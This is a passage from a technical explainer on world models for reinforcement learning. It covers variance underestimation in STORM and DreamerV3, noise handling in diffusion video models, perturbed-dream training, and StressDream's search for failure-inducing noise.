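*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines random latents with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) say in *STORI* that STORM's stochastic modelling is partly for robustness, but their tests show that random latents don't ensure that a model captures its environment's randomness.

One study modified Atari games to add several kinds of uncertainty. In its Breakout example, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it. The study trained DreamerV3 and STORM for 100,000 steps per run, with three runs in each version of a game. Adding random events raised its measure of how much the models underestimated variance from 1.25 to 300 for DreamerV3 and from 1.32 to 325 for STORM. Performance in Breakout fell to 15% of its level in the ordinary game.

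If the tests used the same 15% chance as the example, the lost rewards alone would explain only a small part of that fall. But Barsainyan and colleagues did not test agents that learn without a world model, so we can't tell from the score how much of the fall came from errors in the model. The variance measurements are more direct evidence.

When a world model underestimates variance, sampling at a temperature above 1 might make its rollouts more realistic, but only for outcomes the model already gives some probability.

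### Why temperature doesn't transfer easily to diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to restore data that the training program has corrupted with noise. To generate a video, the model starts with pure Gaussian noise and removes it step by step, guided by the earlier frames and the robot's actions. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a common form of this procedure, the initial noise completely determines the video once the history and actions are fixed. Drawing new initial noise produces a different possible future, as a new draw from M's mixture did.

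Multiplying the initial noise by $\sqrt{\tau}$ does not have the same effect as raising M's temperature, because these models use so many random numbers. Ctrl-World, a video model for robot arms, starts from 57,600 of them. The length of such a vector is almost always close to $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. At $\tau = 1.15$, the length would increase by 7% to about 257, which is 25 standard deviations above normal, so the network has essentially never trained on noise like that.

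Seo and colleagues warn that noise outside the usual range can produce implausible videos. Widening the noise could therefore damage the images instead of making rare events more frequent. Setting the noise to zero, which corresponds to a very low temperature, would also put it far outside that range.

### Noise in past frames

Noise can also help limit compounding error. A video model usually trains on clean recorded frames, but in a rollout it has to continue from its own imperfect ones, and the images can degrade until they no longer resemble the environment.

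*Diffusion forcing* prepares the model for imperfect frames by adding a different, randomly chosen amount of noise to each time step of a training video. *FlockWorld* (2026), which simulates several agents at once, tests this method because it exposes the model to the kind of corrupted history it has to use in a rollout. Hafner and colleagues use diffusion forcing in Dreamer 4, which can generate the next frame from clean or lightly noised history. They report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data.

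Suppose that generating each frame adds an error of one unit, and that the model multiplies the error already in the previous frame by $g$. After $n$ frames, the total error is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1} = \frac{1-g^n}{1-g}.$$

If $g = 1.1$, the error after 50 frames is about 1,160 units. If training with noisy history reduces $g$ to 0.8, the error never exceeds 5 units.

Bishop's result about noisy inputs helps explain the reduction. It fits much better here than in Ha and Schmidhuber's dream, because the noise affects only the history the model receives and the target is still the correct next frame.

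This use of noise improves the simulator, whereas a higher temperature deliberately makes it harder for the policy. A more stable simulator can reduce exploitation by removing the visual errors that build up late in a rollout. But if a policy makes a fireball vanish, the empty room that follows looks like an ordinary frame, so training with noisy history does not specifically teach the model to restore the fireball. A stable simulator might even let the policy use such an exploit for longer.

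Training with noisy history may also teach the model to rely too little on small details that matter for the task, such as a fireball, if the added noise hides them in the earlier frames.

### Dreams that researchers perturb on purpose

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, tested whether perturbed dreams help a policy generalise. The idea comes from a neuroscience hypothesis that strange dreams keep the human brain from overfitting to everyday experience. Their world model follows DreamerV3's design, with 32 categorical variables of 32 classes each.

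The agent first played a million steps in 200 levels of a game, while the world model and policy trained. The program then froze the world model and trained the policy for another million steps in imagined rollouts of 16 steps. It altered each imagined state with probability 1/16, so an average rollout contained one altered state. Franceschelli and Musolesi tried three kinds of alteration:

- *Random swing* adds Gaussian noise to the model's memory and gives each categorical variable a 50% chance of being redrawn at random. About 15 of the 32 variables change at once, compared with about five single jumps spread over a whole rollout from the 1% mixture.
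- *DeepDream* decodes the state into an image and adjusts the state to increase the activity of a layer in the image encoder, which produces hallucination-like pictures.
- *Value diversification* adjusts the state to change its estimated value as much as possible, up or down. This can suddenly add or remove a goal or an obstacle.

They tested the policies on all possible levels of four games and repeated the training with five random seeds. The results depended on how often a game gave rewards.

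| Game | Rewards | Effect of training in perturbed dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Caveflyer | Sparse | Higher scores, but only slightly above ordinary dreams |
| CoinRun | Very sparse | Higher scores, but only slightly above ordinary dreams |
| Chaser | Very dense | Little benefit, with some risk of harm |
| Plunder | Dense | Little benefit, with some risk of harm |

In the two games with sparse rewards, further training on recorded experience gave only about half the improvement that perturbed dreams gave. But unperturbed dreams did almost as well as perturbed ones when both started from randomly generated states. Starting from random states also worked better than starting from recorded ones. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from extra imagined practice and more varied starting points, and very little from the perturbations. Combining all three perturbations in one training run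 did not help further.

In the games with dense rewards, imagined training of any kind helped little and could make the policy forget what it had already learned. Franceschelli and Musolesi present the scores as learning curves and give no table of final scores.

Unlike the Take Cover tests, the experiment measured how well policies handled new game levels and did not compare their dream scores with their real scores. A small gain on new levels doesn't show that the perturbations removed any exploits.

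### Noise chosen to cause a failure

Rollouts with random noise can easily miss the outcome that matters. If an action has a 5% chance of causing a failure, ten random rollouts will all miss it 60% of the time. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increases the chance of failure to 7.2%, but ten rollouts will still all miss it 47% of the time.

StressDream, the method of Seo and colleagues, searches for initial noise that makes a diffusion model show a failure. A user describes the failure in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then judges whether the generated video shows it. The program changes the noise in the direction that makes the answer "yes" more likely and repeats this for 10 or 20 steps. The goal is to find actions $a$ that solve

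$$\min_a \max_{\epsilon}\; C\big(f(\epsilon, o, a)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the initial noise, $o$ is the observed history, $f$ is the video model and $C$ measures how bad the outcome is. Like RAMBO's adversarial training, this prepares for a bad case, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

An unrestricted search could produce noise so unusual that the resulting video is meaningless. Seo and colleagues therefore penalise noise vectors of abnormal length, correlations between their entries, and unusual frequency patterns. This keeps the noise similar to what the model received in training, whereas temperature scaling would not.

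The first test of StressDream used a simulated car whose steering reversed at random with probability 0.2 at each step. Because the true dynamics were known, it was possible to check whether each planned drive could enter a forbidden circle. StressDream found most of the possible failures and rarely reported a failure for a safe drive. Without the penalty on unusual noise, it often generated crashes that could not happen. Sampling ten random futures produced plausible drives but often missed possible crashes.

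Seo and colleagues collected 100 failed manipulation attempts on a real robot arm and replayed the same actions in Ctrl-World. Random sampling produced a failure in 54% of cases, and StressDream in 94%. Because every real attempt had failed, this test doesn't measure how often StressDream would raise a false alarm. Some examples suggest that it doesn't produce failures everywhere. For instance, it simulated coffee beans spilling from an open bag but not from a closed one.

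Seo and colleagues then used StressDream to improve a robot policy. They had 40 successful demonstrations per task, and reduced a demonstration's weight from 1.0 to 0.1 if its actions could lead to failure in the steered videos. Training on the weighted demonstrations raised the success rate from 39% to 71%, with 20 trials per task. If the test covered all six tasks, the gain is about five standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

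This result supports using chosen noise to filter demonstrations. The policy was never trained by trial and error inside the video model, so the test doesn't show whether chosen noise would stop a policy trained that way from exploiting the model.

Searching for the worst outcome can also make a policy too cautious. In the car test, a drive counted as dangerous if any sequence of steering reversals, however unlikely, could cause a crash. A crash that needs ten particular reversals in a row has a probability of about 1 in 10 million, so random noise would almost never produce it. For many tasks, a policy would do better to ignore that risk.

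Seo and colleagues report that the search for failures can raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing the video, so it can itself exploit a learned model. The search also can't find failures that the video model never learned. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not produce them even with steering.

Computing time is another obstacle, since current video models take several minutes per rollout. At three minutes each, the 1.8 million drives used to evolve the CarRacing controller would take more than ten years on one machine.

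### False successes in video world models

Wang and colleagues point out that a world model's realistic images can hide errors in causality and physics, and that a policy can keep biases it learned from imagined experience even after it stops using the model. For example, a robot might learn a poor grip because cups never slip in the video model, then use the same grip on real cups.

The replayed failures in Ctrl-World show how much room a model's errors can leave for exploitation. When random sampling found 54% of the failures, the other 46% looked like successes. Suppose a program considers ten plans, of which two work and always look successful, and eight fail. On average, about 3.7 of the bad plans also look successful, so almost two thirds of the apparently successful plans would fail in reality. If the model showed 94% of failures, that share would drop to about a fifth. An optimiser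 could do worse than this calculation suggests, because it can search for more plans of the kind that the model wrongly predicts will succeed.

These figures measure optimism about fixed actions, not exploitation by a policy during training. The WEVO experiment shows that reinforcement learning in a video model can greatly improve a real robot's performance despite the model's errors. But this improvement doesn't rule out exploitation, since the policy might have improved more if it had been trained in a more accurate model.

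Most of the remedies in this work do not involve random noise. WEVO used real recordings to adapt its model, *Towards VLA-Dreamer* proposed short rollouts, and Seo and colleagues filtered demonstrations.
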